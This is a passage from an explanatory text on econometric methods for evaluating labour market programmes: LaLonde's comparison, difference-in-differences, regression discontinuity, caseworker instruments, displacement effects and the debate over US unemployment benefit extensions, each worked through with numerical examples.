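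This was almost the case in a trial of Job Training Partnership Act training, which covered about 20,000 Americans in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The researchers excluded the control group from the training for 18 months, and about 60 percent of those offered training received it. Abadie and colleagues used the offer as an instrument to estimate how training changed the distribution of earnings. For women, the proportional gains were largest at the bottom of the distribution. For men, training raised earnings only in the upper half, although policymakers had hoped it would reduce poverty. These results compare the distribution of earnings with and without training. They don't show how much any particular person gained, because training may also have changed who was near the bottom.

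In the published version of the paper, Abadie and colleagues note that the 16 sites were not a random sample of the places that offered such training. The organizers chose them partly for their willingness to take part. The lottery gives a fair comparison within those sites, but the effects may have differed elsewhere.

### LaLonde's comparison

Most programmes do not assign people at random, so evaluators compare participants with other people and use regression to adjust for differences between them. A randomized trial can test this method. The evaluator replaces the trial's control group with people from an ordinary survey and checks whether regression gives the same estimate as the trial. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, did this with the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American programme of the mid-1970s.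 The programme guaranteed jobs lasting 9 to 18 months to participants chosen at random from qualified applicants, who were women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and young people who had left school early.

LaLonde analysed 297 men from the programme and 425 from the control group. The programme raised the men's 1978 earnings by $886, with a standard error of $476. LaLonde then replaced the controls with men from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics and the Current Population Survey, and with subgroups of these men whose circumstances were more like the participants'. The table gives some of the estimates, in 1982 dollars. Those in the last column are adjusted for all the observed variables, including 1975 earnings, and have standard errors in brackets.

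| Comparison group | Earnings in 1975 | Raw difference in 1978 | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Difference in growth, 1975–78 | Adjusted for everything observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental controls | 3,027 | 886 | 798 | 847 | 662 (506) |
| Panel Study, all men | 19,056 | −15,578 | −8,067 | 425 | −1,228 (896) |
| Panel Study, men out of work | 2,611 | 697 | −509 | 242 | 397 (1,103) |
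| Population Survey, all men | 13,650 | −8,870 | −4,416 | 1,714 | −805 (484) |
| Population Survey, poor men out of work | 2,729 | −1,300 | 224 | −1,637 | 1,466 (984) |

The choice of method hardly matters with the experimental controls, but with the survey groups the estimates depend heavily on both the method and the group, and many have the wrong sign. LaLonde also tried a method by Heckman that models who enters a programme as well as what they earn. Its estimates for men were usually closer to the experimental result, but they still ranged from −$1,333 to +$213.

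Some of the estimates in the table are close to $886, but an evaluator without the trial would not have known which ones to believe. For men, for instance, the differences in growth often came fairly close, but there was good reason to reject them, because the participants' earnings had fallen shortly before the programme and would probably have recovered somewhat without it.

A natural check is to apply the method to earnings in 1975, before the programme started, when the true effect must be zero. LaLonde found that a comparison group could fail this check and still give an accurate estimate, or pass it and give a wrong one. For women, the experimental estimate was $851, with a standard error of $307. One comparison group gave an estimate of $870 after adjustment for age, schooling and race, but it failed the check, with a gap of about $1,500 in 1975. Another group, 118 women on welfare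 who were out of work, passed the check and gave similar estimates with every method, but these were all around $3,000, more than three times the experimental figure.

The control group's earnings explain this error. Between 1975 and 1979, they rose from $877 to $3,819 without the programme, while those of the 118 women from the survey rose only from $937 to $1,602. The women from the survey were about seven years older on average, although LaLonde describes the two groups as nearly the same. They also had not applied for a job programme. Women who apply may be more ready to return to work, a difference that earnings in a single earlier year could not show.

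LaLonde concluded that evaluations without random assignment might contain "large and unknown biases". The trial was small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on men runs from about −$50 to +$1,820. The trial is therefore an imprecise standard for judging other methods, but it is precise enough to show that estimates of −$4,000 or −$8,000 are badly wrong.

### Adjusting for observed differences

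The caseworkers' example shows when adjustment can work. If the evaluator has a record of each jobseeker's prospects, the evaluator can compare trainees with other people who had the same prospects. Weighting the two comparisons by the trainees' numbers gives

0.8 × (30 − 90) + 0.2 × (10 − 50) = −56

which is exactly the effect on the treated. With X for the recorded characteristics, this requires participation to be unrelated to Y(0) among people with the same X:

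D ⊥ Y(0) | X

Statisticians call this unconfoundedness. It is Carlson and Shephard's condition for a national series, applied to people instead of months.

The comparison also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of participant must have similar people outside the programme. If the caseworkers had sent everyone with poor prospects on the course, there would be nobody to compare them with. A linear regression would still produce an estimate by extrapolating from people with good prospects. LaLonde's regressions had to extrapolate a lot, since 17 percent of the men in the programme were married, compared with 87 percent of the men in the full Panel Study group, and the Panel Study men earned six times as much.

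In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba argued that better methods could solve LaLonde's problem. They estimated each man's propensity score, the probability of being in the programme given his characteristics, and compared participants with men from the surveys who had similar scores. They used only the men whose earnings in 1974 were known, which left 185 participants and 260 controls. In this sample, the experimental effect was $1,794, about twice LaLonde's figure, and their propensity-score estimates came close to it.

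The success did not extend to LaLonde's original sample of men, where Smith and Todd (2001, 2005) found that modern methods failed to reproduce the experimental result. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reached the same conclusion after reanalysing the data with a range of methods, including several based on machine learning. Most of their estimates for that sample were negative.

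They also examined Dehejia and Wahba's sample in detail. To improve overlap, they dropped participants who had no counterparts in the survey and matched each remaining participant to one man with a similar propensity score. They applied the same selection to the experimental data, which is why the experimental effect changes in the table.

| Source of comparison men | Raw difference | Adjusted estimates | Experimental effect |
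|---|---|---|---|
| Population Survey, full sample | −8,497 | All positive, several close to 1,794 | 1,794 |
| Population Survey, matched | 1,483 | All close to 1,911 | 1,911 |
| Panel Study, full sample | −15,204 | From 4 to 2,420 | 1,794 |
| Panel Study, matched | −1,505 | All negative | 306 |

Matching made the methods' estimates similar to one another in both surveys, but they were close to the trial's estimate only in the Population Survey. (In the Panel Study, the matched samples were so small that the difference from the trial was not statistically significant.) Similar estimates are therefore weak evidence that any of the methods is right, because they all adjust for the same recorded characteristics and miss the same unrecorded ones.

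Even the good results for the Population Survey look less convincing when Imbens and Xu estimate how the effect varied with participants' characteristics. With the experimental controls, the estimates ranged from −$236 to +$3,817. With the full survey group, they ranged from −$5,667 to +$7,102, although the average was about right. Matching narrowed the survey range to between −$2,877 and +$5,758.

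Imbens and Xu then repeated LaLonde's check on earnings in 1975, this time adjusting for earnings in 1974. The experimental data gave an effect close to zero, as they should. Every method gave a large negative effect with either survey, before and after matching. This is a serious warning about the estimates for 1978, but it doesn't prove them wrong. They adjust for earnings in 1975, which the check has to leave out, and that might remove the bias. The check also cannot show whether some unrecorded trait, such as perseverance, affected both who joined the programme and what they later earned.

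The same methods can pass the check when the data are better. Imbens and Xu applied them to a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which researchers had used to study how large prizes affect earnings from work. The survey recorded six years of earnings before the win, and the check showed no sign of bias.

Smith (2000) argued that economists spent too much time on the choice of method and too little on the quality of the data. The men in LaLonde's comparison groups came from different labour markets from the participants, so a factory closure in a participant's city might not have affected the comparison men. Micro data remove the effect of common shocks only if the people being compared experience the same shocks.

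## Causal comparisons in micro data without random assignment

A ministry that cannot hold a lottery may still have plenty of data. Suppose it has records on a million jobseekers, half of whom took the training course, and caseworkers again mostly chose people with poor prospects. If the records don't include prospects, comparing trainees with the others gives a difference in unemployment of −32 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.1 points. The true effect on the trainees is −56 points. With only 1,000 records, the standard error would be about 3 points. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to a million therefore makes the estimate about 30 times as precise but does not reduce the bias of 24 points.

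Participation is weakly exogenous for the −32, because an analyst can estimate that number without studying how caseworkers choose participants. Estimating the effect of the course requires studying that choice. Economists look for a law, a date or an office routine that gave some people a treatment and not others, for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a government introduces a programme in some towns only. Those towns may always have had higher unemployment, and unemployment may be falling everywhere. Difference-in-differences removes both problems by comparing changes:

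effect = (programme towns after − programme towns before) − (other towns after − other towns before)

Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, apply this formula to Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. They compare 978 counties in states that opened it to more adults in 2014 with 1,222 counties in states that had not by 2019. Between 2013 and 2014, deaths per 100,000 adults under 65 rose by 3.7 in the first group and 6.3 in the second. The estimated effect is 3.7 − 6.3 = −2.6, with a standard error of 1.5. These averages give populous counties more weight, and the estimate is +0.1 if every county counts equally. The first estimate is for the average adult and the second is for the average county. Baker and colleagues offer both only as illustrations.

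The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the policy the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups:

E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | programme] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | no programme]

Difference-in-differences allows the groups to start at different levels, but assumes that their outcomes would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Random assignment would make the groups comparable on average. Without it, whether the trends are parallel depends on why governments adopted the policy. If towns adopt a programme because their unemployment has always been high, the difference in levels cancels out. If they adopt it because of a temporary local slump, the estimate attributes the recovery to the programme, as it also would if the evaluator used a last-value forecast as the counterfactual.

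Trends that are parallel on one scale are usually not parallel on another. If unemployment rises from 8 to 9 percent in the programme towns and from 4 to 5 percent elsewhere, both increases are one percentage point, so the estimated effect in percentage points is zero. But the proportional increase is an eighth in the programme towns and a quarter elsewhere, so an analyst who used logarithms would conclude that the programme had cut unemployment by 10 percent.

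Nobody can test parallel trends directly, because the assumption is about what would have happened without the policy. Analysts usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. If the data began before a local slump in the programme towns, this check would show that unemployment had recently risen only there. It would not reveal an unrelated event that hit those towns in the year the policy began.

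### When places adopt a policy at different times

Most policies spread gradually. For years, economists handled this with a regression that gives each town and each year its own constant:

y = town constant + year constant + β·D + error

where D is 1 once a town has the programme. With two groups and two years, β is exactly the difference-in-differences. With more adoption dates, it can have the wrong sign. Suppose the programme lowers unemployment by 1 point in its first year and by 4 points in its second, and nothing else changes.

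| Unemployment, percent | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns that start in year 2 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Towns that start in year 3 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the two groups are equally large, the regression gives β = +0.5, although the programme reduced unemployment wherever it ran. The regression averages two comparisons:

early starters against late starters, years 1 to 2: −1 − 0 = −1

late starters against early starters, years 2 to 3: −1 − (−3) = +2

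In the second comparison, towns that already have the programme serve as the controls. Their unemployment is still falling because of it, which makes the late starters look worse. Econometricians call this a "forbidden comparison", as *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) notes. Written in terms of the three effects in the table, the estimate is

β = 1 × (−1) − 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−1) = +0.5

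so the largest reduction in unemployment enters with a negative weight. Adding a third group of equal size that never starts the programme would change β to −1. That has the right sign but is only half the average effect of −2.

D could be weakly exogenous for the +0.5, which is a valid parameter of the conditional model but isn't the effect of the programme in any town or year.

Baker and colleagues advise researchers to build estimates from clean comparisons. For each group of towns and each year, the analyst takes the change since the last year before the programme and subtracts the change over the same period in towns that still have no programme. With the third group as the comparison, this gives −1, −4 and −1, which the analyst averages. *An Averaging Alternative to Pre-Trend Testing* (2026) notes that the comparison towns can be those that never adopt the programme or those that have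 not adopted it yet, and that each choice requires its own version of parallel trends. Another method estimates the town and year constants only from observations without the programme, uses them to predict what the other observations would have been without it, and averages the gaps between actual and predicted outcomes. This is close to the forecast-based evaluations of national policies, except that the year constants come from towns without the programme.

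Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, measured how much the problem matters in published research by using AI agents to search ten economics journals and rerun 1,430 regressions from 116 papers. The estimate changed sign in 14.9 percent of comparisons with the clean-comparison method and in 12.0 percent with the prediction method. Many of these reversals were noise. Only 3.9 and 2.8 percent of comparisons, respectively, had both a change of sign and a statistically significant difference between the estimates. The newer methods also had larger standard errors, by 9 percent for predictions and by 40 percent for clean comparisons, which is roughly equivalent to losing half the data. Hull concludes that negative weights may be less serious in practice than in theory. That seems right for simple regressions like these, which had no controls that change over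 time, but the newer methods rely on parallel trends as much as the old one does.

### Minimum wages and jobs

The American debate on minimum wages shows how much can depend on the parallel trends assumption even when researchers agree on the design. Cengiz, Dube and colleagues studied 138 increases in state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016 in *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (2019). They compared the number of jobs that disappeared below the new minimum with the number that appeared at or just above it. The total number of low-wage jobs was essentially unchanged over the five years after an increase.

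One version of their analysis avoids forbidden comparisons by giving each minimum wage increase its own panel of data, from three years before the increase to five years after. The controls are states that did not change their minimum wage during this period or for several years before it. In this version, jobs below the new minimum fell by about 1.7 percent of total employment, and jobs paying up to $5 more than the minimum rose by almost as much.

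*Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* (Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, 2026) uses the same design and data and finds that minimum wages reduce employment. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez object that Cengiz and colleagues divided the number of jobs by the current population. If a state of a million people with 500,000 jobs loses 2 percent of both, the ratio is still one half, although 10,000 jobs are gone. They found significant job losses when they held the population in the denominator constant or used the logarithm of employment. They also found losses among jobs that the original analysis excluded because they paid too much or too little.

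Their objection is fair if higher minimum wages cause people to leave or stay away. But states that raise their minimum wages may have slower population growth for other reasons, such as expensive housing. Employment would then have grown more slowly there even without the increase, and dividing by population would correct for a difference in trends rather than hide an effect of the minimum wage. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing why the population changed.

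### Regression discontinuity

Some rules treat people differently on either side of a threshold. Between 1987 and 1999, Germans with long work records could claim unemployment benefits for up to 12 months if they were under 42 when they claimed, and for up to 18 months if they had just turned 42. The limit rose again at 44 and 49. Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2012), in *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance over the Business Cycle*, used these age limits to estimate whether longer benefits keep people out of work for longer. Their equation is

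y = β0 + β1·D + f(age) + error

where y is the number of months until the person's next registered job (capped at 36) and D is 1 for people at or above the age limit. The function f is a straight line that may have a different slope on each side. They fitted the equation to people within two years of each limit, so β1 is the jump in y at the limit itself.

| Age limit | Maximum months of benefits | Additional months without a job | Per extra month of benefits |
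|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 to 18 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 44 | 18 to 22 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 49 | 22 to 26 | 0.43 | 0.11 |

Simply comparing people just under 42 with those just over 49 would exaggerate the effect. The younger group spent about 15.6 months without a job, compared with 20.3 months for the older group, who could claim benefits for 14 months longer. The three jumps account for only 1.6 months of this 4.7-month difference. The rest comes from the gradual rise with age, which would presumably have occurred under any benefit rules.

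The design assumes that everything else that affects the outcome changes smoothly at the threshold, so people aged 41 and 11 months should have much the same prospects as people who have just turned 42. Weak exogeneity does not require this. Age alone determines the maximum length of benefits for these workers, so a forecaster could use a curve in age with a step at 42 and ignore benefits. The forecasts would be equally good whether the step came from benefits or from another rule that applied from the same birthday. Only knowledge of German law can justify attributing the step to benefits. Schmieder and colleagues left out a further age limit, at 54, because early retirement becomes common around that age and its rules interact with unemployment benefits.

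The design can also fail when people choose which side of the threshold to be on. Someone who loses a job a few weeks before turning 42 could wait until after the birthday to claim. Schmieder and colleagues found a slight excess of claims just after the 42nd and 49th birthdays, at most a few hundred among about 450,000 spells around each limit. As a worst case, they assumed that everyone who had waited was among those who took longest to find work, and moved these people back across the threshold. The effect at 42 was still 0.095 months per extra month of benefits. They also ran 21 tests for jumps in recorded characteristics at the limits. Two were significant at the 5 percent level, both for small increases in the share of women.

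A change in the law provides more convincing evidence. In April 1999, the age limits rose from 42 and 44 to 45 and 47, and the jumps in time spent without a job moved to the new ages. If something else about turning 42 had caused the original jump, that jump should have stayed at 42.

The estimates apply to people close to these ages who had worked for at least 52 of the previous 84 months without claiming benefits. They were more likely to be men, and had earned more, than other unemployed Germans of their age. The jumps do not directly measure the effect on a 25-year-old or the effect of three years of benefits. They also omit any effect of longer benefits on the labour market as a whole, because people on both sides of the threshold look for work in the same market. Schmieder and colleagues repeated the estimates for each year over two decades and found that the effect per extra month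 was fairly stable across booms and recessions.

### Natural instruments

An office routine can sometimes serve as an instrument, just as a lottery for training places can. Many Danish job centres allocate jobseekers to caseworkers by day of birth, so one caseworker might see people born between the 1st and the 7th of any month, and a colleague those born between the 8th and the 15th. Some caseworkers send more people to classroom training than others do, so a jobseeker's chance of receiving it depends partly on their day of birth.

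Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2025), in *What Works for the Unemployed?*, used this routine to estimate the effect of classroom training. Their instrument Z is the share of the caseworker's other jobseekers who were assigned to training. It leaves out the person's own assignment, which could reflect that person's prospects. They then estimate two equations:

D = δ·Z + controls + error

Y = β·D̂ + controls + error

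D is 1 if the person is assigned to training within a year, and D̂ is the value that the first equation predicts. The controls include the job centre and the year, so the comparison is between people who entered the same office in the same year. (The full equations also include on-the-job training, which has its own instrument.)

As with an offer of training, dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in participation gives the average effect on compliers, who here are the people one caseworker would send on the course and another would not. If one caseworker sends 30 percent of jobseekers and a keener colleague sends 40 percent, the estimate applies to the 10 percent whom only the keener colleague would send. It doesn't depend on the effect for the 30 percent who take the course whichever caseworker they see.

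As before, this holds only if the keener caseworker sends everyone to the course whom the other would have sent. Suppose the keener caseworker sends an additional 15 percent of jobseekers, for whom the effect is −40, but doesn't send 5 percent whom the other would have sent, for whom it would have been −60. The ratio is then (−6 + 3)/0.10 = −30, which is not the effect for either group. Humlum and colleagues checked this by dividing jobseekers into groups, and found that caseworkers who were keener on training for some groups were also keener for the others.

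The assumption that birthdays are unrelated to job prospects holds up well. Dozens of characteristics from before the job loss, including earnings and education, do not jointly predict the assigned caseworker's tendency to assign training when the birthday rule determines the assignment. They do predict this tendency for the caseworker whom jobseekers actually met, because offices sometimes depart from the rule for reasons related to the jobseeker. Humlum and colleagues therefore used the caseworker assigned by the rule rather than the one each jobseeker met.

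The harder assumption to defend is that these caseworkers affect employment only through training. A caseworker who likes courses may also give better advice. Going from the least to the most training-inclined caseworker in an office raises the chance of training by only 8 percentage points. If the most inclined caseworkers also raised employment by 1 percentage point more than the least inclined in some other way, the estimated effect of training would be too high by 1/0.08 = 12.5 percentage points.

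Caseworkers' training habits were largely unrelated to their experience, their caseload and how soon they first met jobseekers. These habits also had no effect on the employment of people who never met a caseworker, which makes it unlikely that birthdays matter in themselves. But this check could not detect an effect of better advice, because these people received none. A check on people very unlikely to get training could detect one, but it covers only 5,012 people and is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

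Humlum and colleagues estimate that, for people whose assignment depended on the caseworker, training raised employment by 21 percentage points and working time by 29 hours a month two years after the job loss. These are very large effects for courses that last 52 days on average. The positive sign seems more credible than the exact size, because even slightly better advice would greatly inflate the estimate. They also estimate positive effects for people who are harder or easier to persuade into training, and infer that the result applies more widely.

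### More data and better forecasts

Humlum and colleagues also ran an ordinary regression on the same data, covering about 167,000 spells of unemployment. Even with the full set of controls, it gave a negative estimate of training's effect on employment. A method that accounts for when people start training still gave a loss of 13 hours a month after two years. Humlum and colleagues attribute the difference to selection, because the ordinary estimates stayed negative when they reweighted the sample to resemble the people whose assignment depended on the caseworker. A jobseeker who expects a job offer may tell the caseworker and avoid the course, but the register does not record that conversation, so adding more records from the same register would not supply the missing information.

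The ordinary regression would forecast more accurately, just as +0.5 forecast better than −0.5 in the training economy. In the example of the million jobseekers, predicting each person's unemployment with the difference of −32 points gives a mean squared error of 0.218, compared with 0.226 when using the true average effect of −50 points and the best possible constant.

The instrumental estimate also needs information that weak exogeneity would allow the analyst to ignore. It divides the difference in employment between caseworkers' clients by the difference in their training, and the training difference comes from the marginal model, which describes who gets trained. The distribution of employment given training does not show that a job centre assigned people to caseworkers by birthday. Humlum and colleagues found this rule by matching caseworkers' appointments to their clients' dates of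 birth.

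## From effects on individuals to an aggregate forecast

Humlum and colleagues estimated that classroom training raised employment by 21 percentage points among the Danish jobseekers they studied. The study compared jobseekers with one another, so it measured how training changes one person's chances relative to another's. A forecast that 10,000 more places would put 2,100 more people in work would be too high if trainees took jobs that other people would have got.

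### What drops out of the comparison

Suppose the ministry holds another lottery for 500 training places among 1,000 jobseekers. A month later, 30 percent of the winners and 80 percent of the losers are unemployed, a difference of −50 percentage points. In total, 550 people are unemployed.

Two explanations fit these figures. In the first, there is a slump, and 80 percent of all jobseekers would have been unemployed without the programme. Training has then reduced unemployment by 250 people, from 800 to 550. In the second, there is no slump, and only 70 percent would have been unemployed, but some of the winners took jobs that losers would otherwise have found. Training has then reduced unemployment by only 150 people, from 700 to 550.

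Let s be the share of jobseekers who take the course, and let D be 1 for each person who takes it. Both stories have the form

risk of unemployment = a + g·s + b·D

where a is the risk without any programme, b is the effect of a person's own participation and g is the effect of the programme's size on everybody. Then

difference between winners and losers = b

change in the overall unemployment rate = (b + g)·s

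In the example with displacement, b is −0.5 and g is +0.2, so a thousand places reduce unemployment by 300, not the 500 we would calculate from the lottery alone. Adding jobseekers to the lottery would make the estimate of b more precise, but it would not help estimate g, because s is the same for winners and losers.

Displacement is only one part of g. A larger supply of trained workers may hold down wages and encourage firms to hire, but the taxes that pay for the courses may discourage hiring. Trainees who find work spend more, which creates jobs for others. So g can be positive or negative, and an evaluator who reports b as the effect of the policy assumes that g is zero.

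### A trial that varied the share of people treated

To estimate g, an evaluator needs places with different values of s. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, report a French trial that set those values by lottery. Private agencies offered intensive job-search counselling to graduates under 30 who had been out of work or underemployed for at least six months. The government paid the agencies in full only if the client found a job and was still employed six months later.

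The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each of five shares: 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. They drew that share of the eligible jobseekers in each area and offered them counselling. The table gives the results after eight months for the 11,806 people in the survey who had not reported having a job at the start. The outcome is whether they had found a stable job, meaning a permanent contract or one of at least six months. A little over a third of them had.

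| Comparison | Difference in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Offered counselling, against others in the same areas | +2.5 | 1.2 |
| Not offered it in programme areas, against areas without the programme | −2.1 | 1.3 |
| Offered counselling, against areas without the programme | +0.3 | 1.1 |

An ordinary trial would have produced only the first row. The second row suggests that most of this gap arose because the programme worsened outcomes for people without an offer.

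About 43 percent of those offered counselling took it up. Compared with similar people in the same areas, participants were 5.7 points more likely to have a stable job. Subtracting the 2.1 points that others lost leaves a gain of 3.6 points over areas without the programme, if displacement would have hurt participants as much as anyone else. Those who declined the offer bore the displacement without receiving the counselling, so the average effect of an offer is

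0.43 × 3.6 − 0.57 × 2.1 = 0.35

which is the third row of the table, apart from rounding.

Crépon and colleagues also translate the estimates into jobs. For every 1,000 participants, 36 found a stable job because of the programme, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 untreated people in the same areas missed out on one, a loss of 2.1 percentage points. Even the participants' gains had disappeared after twelve months, according to a summary of the trial by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized evaluations.

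The trial provides better evidence that displacement can matter than of how large it is. The loss to people without an offer is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the net loss of 12 jobs could easily be zero or a gain. If displacement caused these losses, they should have grown with the share of people treated, but the data could not confirm this. The test was weak because eligible graduates made up only 19 percent of young jobseekers on average, so raising the share of graduates with an offer from 25 to 75 percent raised the share among all young jobseekers by less than 10 percentage points. The losses were also concentrated among men, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain.

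The areas where every eligible jobseeker received an offer come closest to a national programme. Eligible jobseekers there were 2.0 points more likely to have a stable job than those in areas without the programme, with a standard error of 1.4. Although this estimate looks more encouraging than the 0.3, it includes displacement only among eligible jobseekers, such as those who declined the offer. It omits any losses among people who were not eligible, such as less educated workers, because the survey did not cover them.

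The estimates may also not hold in a different economy. In areas with high unemployment during the recession, people without an offer lost 7.7 points, while elsewhere their loss was not significantly different from zero. This fits the explanation Crépon and colleagues favour, that firms create few additional jobs in a slump however hard people search. If so, the programme would do least for total employment in a slump, which is when a government is most likely to expand it.

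### The missing intercept

Even this design misses effects that reach the whole country. If the government had raised national taxes to pay for the counselling, or if the programme had changed interest rates, the areas without counselling would have been affected too. Macroeconomists call this the "missing intercept" problem, because a regression that compares people or regions usually has a separate intercept for each period, which absorbs any effect they all share.

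*The Missing Intercept* (Wolf, 2023) proposes a way to recover the part of the aggregate effect that household studies miss, for policies that work by changing how much people spend. Its main application is the cheques that the American government sent to households in 2008. Household studies show that recipients briefly spent more, but they cannot show whether this spending raised other people's incomes or pushed up prices and interest rates and crowded out other spending.

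Economists have spent decades estimating how the economy responds to a different kind of spending, namely government purchases. Wolf shows that under certain conditions the economy responds in the same way to a dollar of demand from a household as to a dollar from the government. The missing intercept is then the response of consumption to a matching increase in government purchases:

total effect on consumption = direct effect from household data + response of consumption to equal government purchases

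Suppose the cheques directly raise household spending by $10 billion. Let m be the fiscal multiplier, the increase in national output for each dollar of government purchases. If m is 1, output rises by the amount the government buys, so private spending does not change and the missing intercept is zero. If m is 0.6, purchases of $10 billion crowd out $4 billion of private spending. If we ignore investment and foreign trade, the cheques raise total consumption by $10 billion in the first case and $6 billion in the second.

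This equivalence requires households and the government to buy the same goods and borrow at the same interest rate. The two policies must also have the same direct effect on how much people want to work. The government purchases must follow the same path over time as the household spending, lead to the same future taxes and occur in similar conditions, for example with a central bank that keeps interest rates low. Wolf interprets the evidence on short-lived, debt-financed government purchases as implying a multiplier of about one, and concludes that the cheques raised consumption by roughly the amount found in the household data.

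Wolf tested the method on data from model economies in which its assumptions fail. It overstated the total effect in nearly all of them, because household spending crowds out more private spending than government purchases do. The result is therefore best read as an upper limit, which should be close to the true effect when the extra spending is brief and little of it goes on imports.

The approach does not need a national experiment with cheques, but it does need a good one with government purchases. Governments often spend more in slumps, so an analyst who estimates the multiplier faces the same problem as the forecaster with training places. The method also does not solve the displacement problem for training. A ministry might use Wolf's argument to work out what happens when newly employed trainees spend their wages, but not how many of their jobs would have gone to someone else.

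### The dispute over American benefit extensions

Economists disagree most sharply about the aggregate effect of unemployment benefits. American states normally pay them for up to 26 weeks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the limit rose to as much as 99 weeks, and economists still argue about how much this added to unemployment.

Hagedorn, Karahan and colleagues (2013), in *Unemployment Benefits and Unemployment in the Great Recession*, separate two ways in which longer benefits could matter:

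chance of finding a job = search effort × chance of success per unit of effort

Comparisons between individuals, such as the German study of age limits, capture only the first factor. Longer benefits may also let workers hold out for higher wages, which makes hiring less profitable and leads firms to create fewer jobs. Supporters of the extensions expected the opposite effect, because benefits let unemployed people keep spending.

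Comparing states captures both factors, but the law extends a state's benefits when its measured unemployment rate crosses a threshold. States with long benefits therefore have high unemployment even if benefits have no effect on it, just as months with many training places have high unemployment. The correlation is useful to a forecaster, but it results mostly from the rule.

Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis (2019), in *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions*, looked for extensions that happened by mistake. The rule for extending benefits uses the unemployment rate as first published, which statisticians later revise. For example, a rule might extend benefits by 13 weeks when the published rate reaches 8 percent. If two states both have a true rate of 7.9 percent, but one publishes 7.9 and the other 8.1, only the second extends its benefits. If the revised data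 are accurate, the states differ only by a survey error, and a later gap in unemployment between them measures the effect of the extension.

More generally, the researchers split each state's actual benefit duration into two parts:

actual duration = duration that the revised data would have triggered + error

and used only the variation in the error. They found small effects, and estimated that the extensions raised the national unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

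Hagedorn and colleagues estimated a much larger effect by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, where benefits change abruptly but local economic conditions usually don't. Their estimates imply that unemployment in 2011 would have been 2 percentage points lower without the extensions. That is roughly 3 million people in a labour force of about 154 million, compared with fewer than half a million under the other estimate.

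Part of the disagreement is about expectations. A firm that creates a job cares about wages and profits for as long as the job lasts, so it responds to the benefits it expects in future as well as to current ones. Suppose that job creation n, measured from its normal level, depends on current benefits B and on next quarter's expected job creation:

n(t) = −k·B(t) + 0.9 × expected n(t+1)

An unexpected extension of one week that lasts a single quarter reduces job creation by k. If firms expect the same extension to last 20 quarters, job creation initially falls by almost 9k. A short accidental extension could therefore have little effect even if a long and widely expected one had a large effect.

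To isolate the effect of current benefits, Hagedorn and colleagues subtract a fraction of next quarter's outcome from this quarter's. In the equation above, n(t) − 0.9 n(t+1) equals −k·B(t) plus a forecast error, so expectations drop out. They then use k to calculate the effect of a longer extension. They estimate that 20 extra weeks of benefits for one year raise unemployment by 0.5 points, while 10 extra weeks made permanent raise it by 0.8. Someone who simply compared two states with these policies would conclude that longer benefits reduce unemployment.

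The other part of the disagreement is whether the errors are random. Hagedorn, Manovskii and Mitman (2016), in *Interpreting Recent Quasi-Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions*, criticized an earlier version of the measurement-error study on this point. In the example, a state with a revised rate of 8.1 percent and a published rate of 7.9 should have extended its benefits but did not, so its error is −13 weeks. A state with the two rates reversed has an error of +13 weeks. The second state has longer benefits by mistake, but it also had lower true unemployment before benefits had any effect. A regression that pools such states would make extensions look harmless or even helpful.

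This is a flaw in a simple regression, but an analyst can largely avoid it by comparing states that had the same revised rate at the time, like the two at 7.9 percent. The objection about expectations is harder to answer. Hagedorn and colleagues support it with studies of two unexpected cuts, in Missouri in 2011 and across the country at the end of 2013. These studies imply even larger effects than their border comparison.

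The border comparison also has weaknesses. It assumes that whatever pushed a state over the threshold affected the counties on both sides of its border equally. Hagedorn and colleagues tested this and found that differences in state productivity did not help predict differences between neighbouring counties. Official county unemployment figures also rely partly on state totals, which could create a false jump at the border, but the results hardly changed when the state totals were left out. Their figure of 2 points also depends on employers having correctly foreseen how long the extensions would last.

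The smaller estimate seems safer to use for an extension of a few months, since it comes from extensions of that kind and needs less theory to interpret. A forecaster should allow for a larger effect if the programme will last years. Neither design directly measures nationwide effects, such as the extra spending that benefits in one state generate in the others.

### Adding a policy effect to a baseline

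Once a ministry has a credible national effect, it can combine it with the forecaster's line. In the original training economy, let x0 be the number of places that officials would have chosen by their usual rule. The minister then orders d additional places for reasons that have nothing to do with the outlook. The total is x0 + d, and unemployment next month is

y = −0.5(x0 + d) + 2u + e

Only x0 contains information about weak demand, and the best guess of u is 0.5 x0. The forecast is therefore

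−0.5 x0 − 0.5 d + 2 × 0.5 x0 = 0.5 x0 − 0.5 d

The predictive coefficient applies to the places that officials chose in response to conditions, and the structural coefficient applies to the places that the minister added. If x0 is 1 and d is 2, both in thousands, there are three ways to use the two coefficients:

each coefficient in its place: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5

predictive coefficient for all places: 0.5 × 3 = +1.5

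structural coefficient for all places: −0.5 × 3 = −1.5

The second calculation treats the minister's order as a sign of a slump, and the third leaves out the mild slump that officials were already responding to.

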